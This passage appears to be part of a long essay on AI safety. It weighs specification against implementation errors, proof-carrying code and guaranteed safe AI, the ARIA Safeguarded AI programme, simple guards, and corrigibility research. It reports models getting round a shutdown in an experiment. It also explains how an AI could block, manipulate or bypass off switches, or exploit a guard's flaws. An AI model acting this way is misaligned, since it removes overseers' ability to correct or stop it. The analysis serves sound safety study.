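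### Whether the goal and the engineering come apart

A wrong formal definition of "safe" can count as an error in either the goal or the engineering, though both sides wrote as though the two were separate concerns. Suppose the hospital requires in writing that the robot leave other people room to stop, but the engineer who prepares the proof encodes only the weaker "passive safety". This is an implementation error if the hospital's document is the specification, because the running robot doesn't do what the document requires. But if the specification is the engineer's formula, the robot meets it exactly, and the error is in the specification.

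Someone who distinguishes specification errors from implementation errors can answer that this only shows the need to say which document counts as the specification. Once that is settled, every error is one or the other. The remedies also differ, since verification can find an implementation error but only validation can find a specification error.

The separation also shows where effort will help. If the goal is wrong with probability s, and the engineering of a system with the right goal fails disastrously with probability i, the total risk is

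s + (1 − s) × i

If i is 2.5%, the earlier illustrative figure for a proved design, and s is 90%, the total is 90.25%. Perfect engineering would lower that by only a quarter of a percentage point, which illustrates Yudkowsky's position. If s is instead 1%, the total is about 3.5%, most of it from engineering errors. Someone can therefore agree with Yudkowsky about priorities today and still think engineering errors would be a serious danger once the goal was right.

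Others would merge the two, and their strongest reason is that a goal about the real world needs machinery to connect it to the world. Yudkowsky himself gave a good example while discussing AIXI with Karnofsky. AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent that considers every program able to predict its sensor readings. One of those programs might represent the world as atoms, another as quantum fields and another as something no person would recognise. The agent's designers know what the sensor readings are and can easily write a utility function over them, but writing one over people is hard because nobody knows which part of which program represents a person.

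Muehlhauser listed a related danger: the team might get the utility function and the AI's initial beliefs right, and the AI's values might still change for the worse when it revises its picture of what the world consists of. For example, a goal might refer to "people" through some feature of the AI's early model, and in a later model that feature might pick out something else. This is an implementation error if the specification is about actual people, because the system has stopped following it, but the error is in the specification if that is a formula over the model's variables, because the system still follows it exactly.

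Side-channel attacks in cryptography are a similar case. As MIRI explains, a real computer uses power and gives off radiation while it encrypts, and an attacker can sometimes break the system by measuring these. One could blame the implementation, because the machine didn't behave like the mathematical function in the proof, or the specification, because the definition of security should have mentioned power consumption.

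The distinction is still useful for deciding who should check what. It is less useful for estimating how much danger remains after someone has specified the right goal, because that depends on what counts as part of the specification. If the specification includes a reliable link to real people that survives every change in the AI's model of the world, the remaining danger comes mostly from familiar problems with compilers, processors and proof checkers. If it is only a correct statement in words or symbols, the "engineering" includes much of what the institute regarded as the hard part of Friendly AI.

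### When nobody writes the goal down

In the 2013 meeting, Muehlhauser guessed that the easiest route to very capable AI was a large jumble of machine learning and narrower algorithms, unlike a system designed for safety from the start. Amodei doubted that learned parts were necessarily dangerous. He thought an AI containing a vision system trained on data, for example, could come to understand the vision system's limits. Yudkowsky was happy to put such a part inside a Friendly AI, as long as it only recognised things and made no decisions. He was much more pessimistic about adding a safe design on top of a finished system made of such parts.

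Developers have since gone much further in that direction and now train the whole system. Yudkowsky's position has shifted accordingly. In a later essay for MIRI, he says he would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He is not asking for "provable" alignment (reliably good goals), a perfect match with human values, or certainty. In his view, nobody has a technique for aiming such a system at the right goals, and most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the first critical try. He thinks people would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

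That is much closer to Karnofsky's premises about feedback and irreversibility than the 2012 reply, although that reply already mentioned the penalty for guessing wrong. Yudkowsky also restated his doubts about testing for trained systems. Developers can train a system only at a level where its mistakes are survivable, so any good behaviour it learns has to carry over to a level where mistakes aren't survivable.

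Yudkowsky's view of the odds has changed less. In 2013 he said anyone who could justify a 90% chance of success could push it to 99.99999% with slightly more effort. In the later essay he says a team that could bring the risk below near-certain doom could probably get it under 5% in much the same way. On this view intermediate odds are rare, because people either understand the problem or they don't. A formal guarantee might well improve like that, but doubt about the argument behind it would not shrink in the same way. Such doubt leaves a few per cent of risk, which is in the range he expects a competent team to pass through quickly.

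The case for proofs also looks different for trained systems. A trained system's successor usually comes from another training run, so there may be far fewer than 10,000 rewrites, though each is far larger. If each of ten generations had a 5% chance of acquiring a worse goal, the chance that none of them did would be about 60%, and no known theorem would reduce the 5% risk.

Training also makes the hardest problem one of implementation rather than specification. A model that learns something other than its specified goal has an implementation error, even if the compiler and the processor both work perfectly. Yudkowsky's main worry in 2012 was that people would specify the wrong goal. He later worried that they can't get a system to adopt the right one, which is an implementation problem.

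## The case for machine-checked safety guarantees

People can demand proofs about what a trained model produces, even though the model contains no written goal to prove anything about. If the model writes a program, they can refuse to run it until the model supplies a proof that the program does what they asked. Two proposals build on this idea. Their supporters draw the opposite lesson from Karnofsky and argue that if engineering fails in ways nobody foresees, proofs should cover more of the system, including its hardware and surroundings.

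### Machines that refuse unproved programs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the bolder proposal that powerful computers should run only *proof-carrying code*, which means programs that come with a proof that they meet a stated specification. It argues that this would constrain even a very intelligent system, because no system can prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible. George Necula's 1998 thesis introduced proof-carrying code for modest properties, such as a guarantee that a program never confuses one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend it to anything dangerous. The chips that run AI would check each program's proof and refuse to run any program that lacked one, and DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories would have similar locks.

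Suppose terrorists want to design a virus with an AI, make it in a laboratory and spread it with drones. Under this scheme, the design program, the synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attackers would have to defeat several safeguards.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the proved programs to be neural networks, which they think are too messy to verify. They think a network's great advantage is its ability to learn, and that after training, ordinary code could do the same job just as fast. Either the AI would write what it has learned as code, or a second AI would study the trained network and write the code. They admit that the first method may require an AI about as capable as a person, and that it could be too late by the time one exists.

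Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proving safety is the only path to an AI that people can be sure of controlling. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any statement that holds in every case allowed by a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that because a computer has a finite number of states, if no proof exists that it is safe, some sequence of events must make it unsafe, and a powerful enough AI may find that sequence. They grant that a computer could be safe without anyone having written the proof down, but people would then have to rely on evidence, which an adversary can manipulate.

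This argument establishes less than the word "only" suggests. Gödel's theorem applies to a formal description of the computer, and if that description leaves out heat or a bribed technician, an unsafe machine can still be proved safe. There may also be unsafe sequences that no AI could bring about. Tegmark and Omohundro know that the description can be incomplete, which is why they want hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. They concede that an adversary with enough energy can probably destroy any device, so the network as a whole has to survive such losses.

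### Why the system that writes the proof need not be trustworthy

Suppose a stranger claims to know two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, and offers 83 and 97. Anyone can confirm the claim with one multiplication, without trusting the stranger, even though finding the numbers takes some searching.

A proof checker, like a proof assistant's kernel, evaluates only the proof, so an untrusted AI can write it. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the Metamath proof system that has only 300 lines of code and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. Finding a proof is harder because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length. If each symbol can take two values, there are about a trillion candidates of 40 symbols. Splitting the task into two separate proofs of 20 symbols leaves only about two million, so an AI that chooses good intermediate steps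 has far fewer candidates to search. People don't have to find the proof or even understand it. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but never the checker.

Using a proof checker still requires some trust in the AI. Suppose the hospital asks for a scheduling program and a proof that every parcel arrives within an hour. An AI with bad intentions could write a program that delivers on time and also sends patients' names to a stranger. The proof would still be valid because the specification didn't require the names to stay private. A small checker stops the AI from falsely claiming that a program meets the specification, but the AI can still choose any program that does meet it.

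The specification must therefore withstand a hostile author. Tegmark and Omohundro would keep humans in charge of it, with an AI helping to make sure nothing is missing. People would then need a way to tell whether the AI had deliberately left something out.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 coauthors, including Tegmark and Omohundro, describe a wider family of designs, called guaranteed safe AI, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that tests alone can't give enough confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A guaranteed safe system comes with a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a reliable upper limit on the chance of harm, and producing that guarantee takes three components.

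The *world model* is a mathematical description of what would happen after anything the AI might do. Without one, a verifier can check how outputs depend on inputs (for example, that the robot never receives a command to exceed a certain speed), but not whether somebody gets hurt, which is what people care about. The model doesn't have to predict everything exactly. The parcel robot's proof failed to protect anyone in the wet corridor because it assumed a single value for the brakes' deceleration. If the model instead allows any value between 1 and 2 metres per second squared, the proof has to hold for the weakest braking in that range. The robot then keeps enough clearance for the wet corridor, though still not enough for ice.

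The model can include people in the same way. Nobody can predict where a porter will step next, so the model can allow every step up to a set speed, and the verifier has to check them all. This caution makes the robot less useful, since it may hardly move if it has to be safe whatever anyone does.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. An opaque simulator learned from data ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have checked completely, though AI may have helped write them, rank higher, and models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. One system can combine different kinds, using a rigorous model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

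The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. For the parcel robot, it might require that the chance of hitting anyone while moving stays below one in a million per day. Dalrymple and colleagues want a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimizing. A utility function, by contrast, may always leave room for a higher score. In most of their examples, the specification covers one job and its hazards, so it is narrower than a value specification. The most ambitious specification on their scale would capture everything people might want in every context, but most of their proposals don't need it.

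Even a limited specification can be hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable stand-in for harm may work well until a system starts optimising for it.

The *verifier* establishes how well the AI, or each of its outputs, meets the specification relative to the world model. Their eleven levels of verification range from informal tests, through automated attacks that look for failures, to formal proof. Only the top three give a strong guarantee. They require a known limit on how much a search has left uncovered, a sound upper bound on the chance of failure, or such a bound with a proof short enough for people to read. A formal proof doesn't need to be readable if a small checker can verify it.

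The guarantee can be only as strong as the model. If the world model is wrong with a chance of at most ε at each of n steps, a system proved safe in the model stays safe in reality with a chance of at least

(1 − ε)^n

Even a small ε becomes serious over thousands of steps, as it does with an AI that keeps rewriting itself. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest letting a system run for a limited time and stopping it unless a new verification succeeds. Their system would also compare its observations with the model and switch to a simpler backup when the two don't match. However, no proof supplies the value of ε, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create situations unlike those in which anyone could have measured it.

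### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson argued on LessWrong in 2024 that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, but that the physical systems that matter most for AI safety are too complicated to model accurately enough for a proof. One reader discussed the cargo ship that lost power that year and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. Nobody could prove from basic physics that a ship will keep its power, and a proof from the circuit diagram would be trivial because it would assume that the power sources never fail. Engineers have to choose a level of detail between the two, and can then prove safety only against the threats they have listed.

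Omohundro replied in the comments that engineers can't prevent physical failures but can limit how likely they are, reduce the damage and make them harder for an attacker to cause. He asked why the ship had no anchor that drops when its systems fail, and why the port had no tugboats guiding risky departures. These are good questions, but a port could add tugboats without a formal proof of safety.

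Another commenter objected that a proof would help with the ship's design, but that managers also cut corners, builders make mistakes and crews ignore manuals. Omohundro agreed that this is true today, but he expects robots to do much of the physical work in future, with formal rules for every stage from raw materials to maintenance. That plan relies on the robots and sensors to report the work accurately, so the people checking the ship would first need good evidence that those reports can be trusted.

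Physics could also differ from the model. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), doubted that a safety proof based on current physics would still be relevant after physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that present theories are extremely accurate within known limits, and that the specification can require the system to stay within them. This seems to resolve Goertzel's worry for most machines. A harder problem, which they also mention, is that physics alone can't settle whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure.

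Proponents give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. Second, if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

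The second reply is the weakest of these. An AI might know enough for one harmful plan to succeed, and correct that plan along the way, without anyone knowing enough to rule out every harmful plan. Similarly, a burglar only has to understand one window, while the owner has to understand every way into the house. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that no verifier can use. The third reply is right about assumptions, but a test in a real corridor exposes a robot to the actual floor, including features nobody thought to put in the model.

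The software researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds made related criticisms in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He maintains a widely used tool for testing programs and said he likes formal verification but thinks some papers claim far too much for it. In his view, a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time listing the threats and asking directly whether each one is serious. Both can be done together, since a world model needs such a list anyway, but he is right that the proof adds little if the main doubt is whether the model matches reality.

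Hatfield-Dodds's sharpest example was DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro had written that synthesis machines would not run without a proof of safety, and that design programs would have to prove their products safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds said this demanded "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. In his answer to Dickson, Omohundro said formal methods might someday help to decide which DNA is safe, but that he and Tegmark mainly wanted proofs for more mundane purposes, such as showing that a computation ran correctly or where a component came from. That is a more defensible goal than the one in the 2023 paper. Dalrymple and colleagues had also suggested something easier, a synthesiser that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. Engineers could specify that by comparing each order with a list, but the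 proof would not protect against new pathogens missing from the list.

Hatfield-Dodds also said that even a small modern model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Proofs also often treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, which makes their conclusions irrelevant to the real model. Dalrymple and colleagues can largely avoid this problem, because their verifier may check each output without explaining the model. Tegmark and Omohundro would replace the network with code, but Hatfield-Dodds doubts that software people can read can match machine learning at what it does best. If he is right, developers would lose capabilities by following their scheme and would be tempted to ignore it.

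He was more positive about using AI to produce verified software, but did not see this as a substitute for making AI itself safe. Someone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. A proof that the tool works as specified does not prevent this.

### What the Safeguarded AI programme has built

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme designed by Dalrymple and funded by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act in the world only when the action came with a suitable guarantee. One group of researchers would develop the mathematics and tools, a second would train AI systems to use them, and a third would test the result in real industries. In April 2025 the programme was funding nine teams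 for the industry tests, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

Dalrymple has since cancelled the second part, shortly before applications were due. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said general-purpose AI was improving so fast that he expected many of the skills he had planned to pay for to appear anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

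In May 2026 Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with computer security. Ammann gives as a second reason for the change that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and adds that events have disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. This is also awkward for Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, which needs a worldwide standard for powerful chips. Openly available AI affects whether others will adopt a gatekeeper more than whether the mathematics works.

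Much of the work so far is theoretical. ARIA lists 22 projects that together are meant to produce a single dissertation-length document defining languages for world models, specifications and proofs. One applied team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA is also putting £22 million into eight new projects that use AI to help prove properties of widely used software and hardware, with targets ranging from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The open call requires teams to state which threats and assumptions their proofs cover, and has an outside group attack the results every eight weeks. These terms combine Hatfield-Dodds's list of threats with a proof and a test.

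One reason to expect more such proofs is that AI has begun to write proofs about real software much faster than people can. As Ammann (2026) notes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. She suggests verifying proof checkers themselves, since everything else will depend on them.

None of this amounts to a powerful general-purpose AI that is guaranteed to be safe. The programme now mostly tests whether AI can make ordinary infrastructure harder to attack. Success would show only that part of Dalrymple and colleagues' plan is practical.

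Ammann acknowledges in the letter that a proof is only as strong as its specification and the assumptions beneath it, and that getting these right for a real system remains hard. The programme's plan therefore includes tools that show people unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. According to the plan, how much AI can help people still depends on how reliable and well-intentioned it is, even though nobody should have to trust it blindly. So the supporters of proof accept much of what Wei Dai said in 2011. They disagree with Karnofsky mainly about whether the remaining doubt is small enough, and whether people can reduce it by examining a short list of assumptions.

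### A simple guard for a complex system

A system can also be safer than either of its parts. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) studies safety systems with two parts, called channels. Channel A is complex and presumably has faults, while channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect. For instance, a nuclear reactor could have an elaborate protection system and a very simple one, each able to shut the reactor down. A demand is an occasion on which the protection systems need to act.

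Multiplying the two channels' failure rates would be wrong. Suppose one demand in 1,000 is so unusual that both channels fail on it, and they handle all the others correctly. Each channel has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and so does the whole system, although multiplication would give 1 in a million.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using the chance that B is *imperfect* in place of its failure rate. A perfect channel never fails, so the system can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is perfect is already settled before any demand arrives, and it doesn't depend on which demand that is. The two chances can therefore be multiplied:

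P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on it) × P(B is imperfect)

If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, their combined failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. Showing directly that A fails that rarely would take hundreds of thousands of test trials.

The result holds under several conditions. Littlewood and Rushby assume that either channel can bring the system to a safe state on its own. Switching off a reactor or withholding an AI's answer may be safe, but cutting the controls of a moving car is not, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues want a backup that can stop the car safely. The demands on the system must also resemble those on which engineers measured A's failure rate. "Perfect" must mean more than meeting a specification. In his slides *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby defines it as never failing in operation, with failure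 judged by the safety claims that matter, because a specification may itself be flawed.

The simple calculation also assumes that assessors' beliefs about the two numbers are independent. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that they are not. For example, assessors may think the company is equally likely to have been careful or careless. If it was careful, the numbers are 1 in 10,000 for A and 1 in 1,000 for B. If it was careless, both are 19 times as high. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the average of the products is about 1 in 55,000, nearly twice the risk that the simple calculation gives.

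The figure also applies only to a single demand. After 1,000 independent demands, A has about a 63% chance of having failed at least once, so the limit on the chance of a system failure rises to about 0.63%. After 5,000 it is close to 1%. It can't exceed 1%, because a perfect B stops every failure.

Now let A be a powerful AI that proposes actions and B a simple guard that blocks harmful ones. If the AI searches for a harmful action that the guard will let through, its failures no longer arrive at random. Whenever the guard has a flaw that the AI can find, the AI will produce exactly the action that exploits it. In the worst case, the chance that A fails when B is imperfect rises from 1 in 1,000 to nearly 1, and the limit becomes

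1 × 1/100 = 1/100

This is 1,000 times the original figure for a single demand. But it covers the guard's entire working life, so a longer search can't raise the risk above 1 in 100.

If the 1 in 100 chance that the guard is imperfect is estimated from ordinary use, it is too low for a guard against an AI that searches for flaws. The guard might have a flaw that appears only in response to a message nobody would send by accident. It would count as perfect in ordinary use, but the AI could find that message. The guard also has to block every route to harm, including hardware faults and attempts to persuade its operators to switch it off. A proof can justify a low figure for the routes it covers, but the engineers have to find the others themselves.

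## The case for systems that can be corrected after a mistake

A guard that blocks harmful actions helps only if it is right about every action the AI tries. Some researchers assume that any powerful AI will have a mistake in its goal, code or proof, and look for designs that let people repair it afterwards. They dispute one premise of Karnofsky's argument, that nobody can undo the decision to switch the AI on. If people can stop and change the system, a mistake need not be fatal, and they get feedback that a proof can't provide.

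### A tool that shows plans instead of acting

Karnofsky proposed *tool AI*, software that works out what to do and shows the answer to a person, who decides whether to act on it. His example was Google Maps, where a driver can follow the suggested route, ask for another or ignore it. In his exchange with Tallinn, he sketched a far more capable program of the same kind, which would turn a request into a utility function, predict the outcome of each possible action, score the outcomes and report the best action. An agent (a system that acts on its own) could run nearly the same program but carry out the best action instead of reporting it.

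The difference between an agent and a tool matters when the program contains an implementation error. If a bug makes the program overlook a closed bridge, an agent drives onto the bridge, but a tool only displays the route, which a driver who knows about the closure can reject.

Yudkowsky answered in 2012 that the hard problems of Friendly AI also arise in building the tool. It still has to work out what the user wants, model the world and search for good plans, and an error in any of these can produce a harmful plan. It also needs a formal rule for choosing how to explain the plan. If the rule favours explanations that lead the user to a good outcome, a false explanation may score higher than a true one. People also can't check every plan. If the tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that it predicts will cure cancer, they may be unable to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted.

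A tool can lead to harm even though it doesn't act, but its errors have to get past a person first, unlike an agent's. That check helps a lot with a road route and very little with the protein. People also give it up when it slows them down. As Yudkowsky noted, a car applies stability control without the driver's approval. Some systems will therefore act on their own, and people will need another way to correct them.

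### Why a utility maximiser has reason to resist

Programmers who find a bug today can usually stop the program and change it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked in *Corrigibility* (2015) whether this would still work with a system smarter than its programmers. They call a system *corrigible* if it lets its operators correct it or shut it down.

A utility maximiser isn't corrigible by default. Suppose a bug makes the parcel robot count deliveries and ignore injuries, and a programmer comes to fix it. The robot scores the option "let her fix it" with its current utility function. After the repair it will drive more carefully and deliver fewer parcels, so the option gets a low score. The score stays low even if the robot understands that the programmer meant to give it a different function.

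A robot with the right goal but a false belief about its brakes has reason to accept a correction from someone better informed, because the correction helps it achieve that goal. But if an error has changed its goal, the robot has reason to resist correction just when people most need to correct it.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that the general argument proves much about catastrophes. Staying switched on may help with one goal, but a system can have many goals, including respect for what people want, and a catastrophe would frustrate many of them. This is a good reason not to assume that every system will resist shutdown. It is less reassuring about implementation errors, because a bug in the code that represents people's wishes could remove the system's reason to comply.

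Thorstad also examines an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got round the shutdown and answered further questions in 88 to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions may explain much of the behaviour, and notes that the task involved no serious harm. That makes the experiment weak evidence about catastrophes. But an off switch is meant for the rare occasion when all other safeguards have failed, so a low average rate of resistance is only partly reassuring.

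### Paying a system not to care about its off switch

Soares and colleagues studied a simple form of correction, a shutdown button, and wanted a utility function that meets five requirements:

1. The system shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent the press.
3. It has no reason to cause the press.
4. It builds other systems only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its ordinary goal.

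Giving the system points for shutting down when someone presses the button is safe only if the reward is neither too small nor too large. Suppose the parcel robot expects 10 points from a normal day, gets c points for obeying the button, and expects its operators to press it on half of all days. If it leaves the button alone, it expects 5 + c/2 points. If it blocks the button and loses 1 point in deliveries, it expects 9, which is better whenever c is below 8. If it tricks someone into pressing the button, it gets c for certain, which is better whenever c is above 10. Only values of c from 8 to 10 are safe. If the robot loses just 0.1 points by blocking the button, the safe range shrinks to between 9.8 and 10, and the range moves whenever the robot's prospects change.

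*Utility indifference*, a technique that Soares and colleagues adapted from Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the payment automatically. Let U_N be the ordinary goal and U_S a goal that rewards shutting down. After a press, the system receives U_S plus a correction that depends on its earlier action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

where E means the expected value. The correction makes the system expect the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't pay anything to change the chance of a press. After a press, nothing it does can alter the correction, and it does best by shutting down.

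One of the method's two failures is that, until someone presses the button, the system behaves exactly as if nobody ever will. When it writes software for cranes and diggers, it won't make them stop on command if doing so is even slightly inconvenient. This breaks the fourth requirement.

The system can also gain by arranging its own shutdown. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the correction gives the system the same 10 after tails. The system therefore builds the arm. A system that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing damage after bad luck, so that people would press the button for it.

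Soares and colleagues doubted that penalties for manipulation would help, because the system would still search for gaps in the penalties that let it mislead people. They also noted that "shut down" is hard to define. If a system operating cranes stops them at once, they may endanger people nearby, but if it has to make the site safe first, part of it must keep running. They concluded in 2015 that nobody had a satisfactory solution.

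### A robot that gains by letting people stop it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has a reason to keep its off switch. The robot tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either allow the plan or switch the robot off. The person knows whether the plan is good and chooses accordingly.

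Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10.

| Robot's choice | Plan is good (60%) | Plan is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, because the person stops exactly the plans that would turn out badly. The robot therefore keeps its off switch without any extra reward for doing so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

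The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. At 99% confidence, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, the robot should wait only if e is smaller than the chance it gives to the plan being bad. At 60% confidence it will defer to someone who is wrong up to 40% of the time, but at 99% it will override anyone who is wrong more than 1% of the time. Overriding a person is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then no longer know which plans to suggest.

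The robot in the table will also act without asking if the delay would lose more than 4 points. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the wider framework in which a robot helps a person whose goals it has to learn. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines the assumptions that people play the game once, that they are rational and that their feedback is free, and shows that a minor change to them can make the best policy incorrigible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a person who first tells the robot about their preferences, and finds that when the person is imperfect, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper's example assumes that the person and the robot share the same starting beliefs, which it notes is unlikely in practice.

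All these results assume that the robot has the right kind of uncertainty, and a programming error can prevent that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left errors in the robot's model to future work.

### One wrong sign

Ryan Carey took up such errors with support from MIRI. In the games of Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, the AI can take a safe action worth 1 to the person or a risky action worth

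2 − 52θ

where θ is either 0 or 1 with equal chance. Only the person knows θ. The risky action is therefore worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The AI learns about θ from the person's advice, as in the off-switch game.

In 10% of cases, however, the programmers have made a *sign error*, which makes a system minimise what it was meant to maximise. Here the error affects one term, so the AI's formula is 2 + 52θ. By that formula the risky action is worth 2 or 54, both more than 1. The AI still updates its beliefs about θ when the person gives advice, but because it has no doubt about the formula itself, no belief about θ could change its choice.

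In 5% of games, the AI has the faulty formula and θ is 1. The person loses 50 in each of these games, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other games can add at most 1.9, because no game is worth more than 2. The average is therefore below zero whatever the person does, and it would be better not to run the system. Adding an off switch that the AI can choose whether to obey doesn't help, because the faulty formula gives carrying on a higher value than stopping.

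Carey then wires the switch so that the AI must obey it. The person orders the safe action, and orders a shutdown if the AI starts the risky one. A working AI takes the safe action and earns 1, and a faulty one shuts down and earns 0, so the average is 0.9. But if the AI can reach the same result by a path on which the switch doesn't work, the faulty version takes that path and again causes the heavy loss. A large reward for shutting down makes even the working version switch itself off, which earns 0. A simple form of utility indifference succeeds if avoiding the switch leaves the AI slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it leaves the AI slightly better off, for instance because it can use the switch's parts for something else.

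Other safeguards can fail in a similar way. Milli and colleagues proposed that a system follow the person's orders for a while, test how well it predicts them, and act on its own only if its predictions are good. Carey imagines a system that can't tell a good action from a bad one because a bug gives both the same name. Its predictions look perfect, so it passes the test, and from then on it always takes the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the system will ignore every later order to shut down.

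None of this contradicts the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which requires the system to have correct beliefs. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* says that, as far as its author knows, Hadfield-Menell's group never claimed to have solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions. Carey's games show that a system can be uncertain about what people want, listen to them, and still be impossible to correct because of one character in its code. He chose the 10% and the −50 to make this point clearly, so the games don't measure how often such errors happen.

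### The part that does the correcting is software too

Carey concludes that shutdown shouldn't depend on the whole system being correct. He wants a small, simple module that watches for the shutdown command and whose code engineers could verify rigorously. In his framework, this module must be able to override the rest of the system, which must have a small incentive to keep the module and no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it. These conditions should hold even if the programmers have made large errors elsewhere.

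If software always contains errors, the module may contain them too, as may a second module added to watch over the first, and so on for each further module. Carey accepts that some part of the system must work for a shutdown button to work.

But a small module is much easier to get right than a whole value specification and the machinery to pursue it. The module's central requirement is short (stop the machine when the command arrives), and engineers have already verified several thousand lines of code in seL4. The module also doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. If a proved design has the 2.5% chance of disaster used earlier as an illustration, and the module fails independently in 1% of those cases, the chance of disaster falls to 0.025%.

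However, this calculation counts only faults inside the module, and Carey's conditions about incentives concern everything outside it. A proof about a small program can't show that a large, faulty system has no reason to disable it. If the larger system bypasses a perfectly coded module in half of the cases where the system fails, the risk is still about 1.25%. The reply is therefore stronger for ordinary accidents, such as a system that gives bad orders but leaves its off switch alone, than for an optimiser whose faulty goal gives it a reason to bypass the switch.

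*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers three reasons a system far more capable than people might accept correction, and raises an objection to each. The system might value being corrected, but someone would have to instil that value, which is the original problem. Its architecture might make escape impossible, but nobody has demonstrated such an architecture at that level of capability. Or it might be too weak to escape, which contradicts the assumption that it is far more capable than people. This argument is persuasive about superintelligence, but many weaker systems will do serious damage before any of them can defeat a well-built off switch, and being able to correct those systems is valuable.

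Value learning faces the same regress, because the system has to treat an order to stop as evidence of what the person wants. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls this premise a separate engineering commitment, since nobody can infer both a person's goals and their rationality from behaviour alone. If the engineers underestimate the person's rationality, the system will dismiss the order as a mistake.

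### Recent attempts to prove corrigibility

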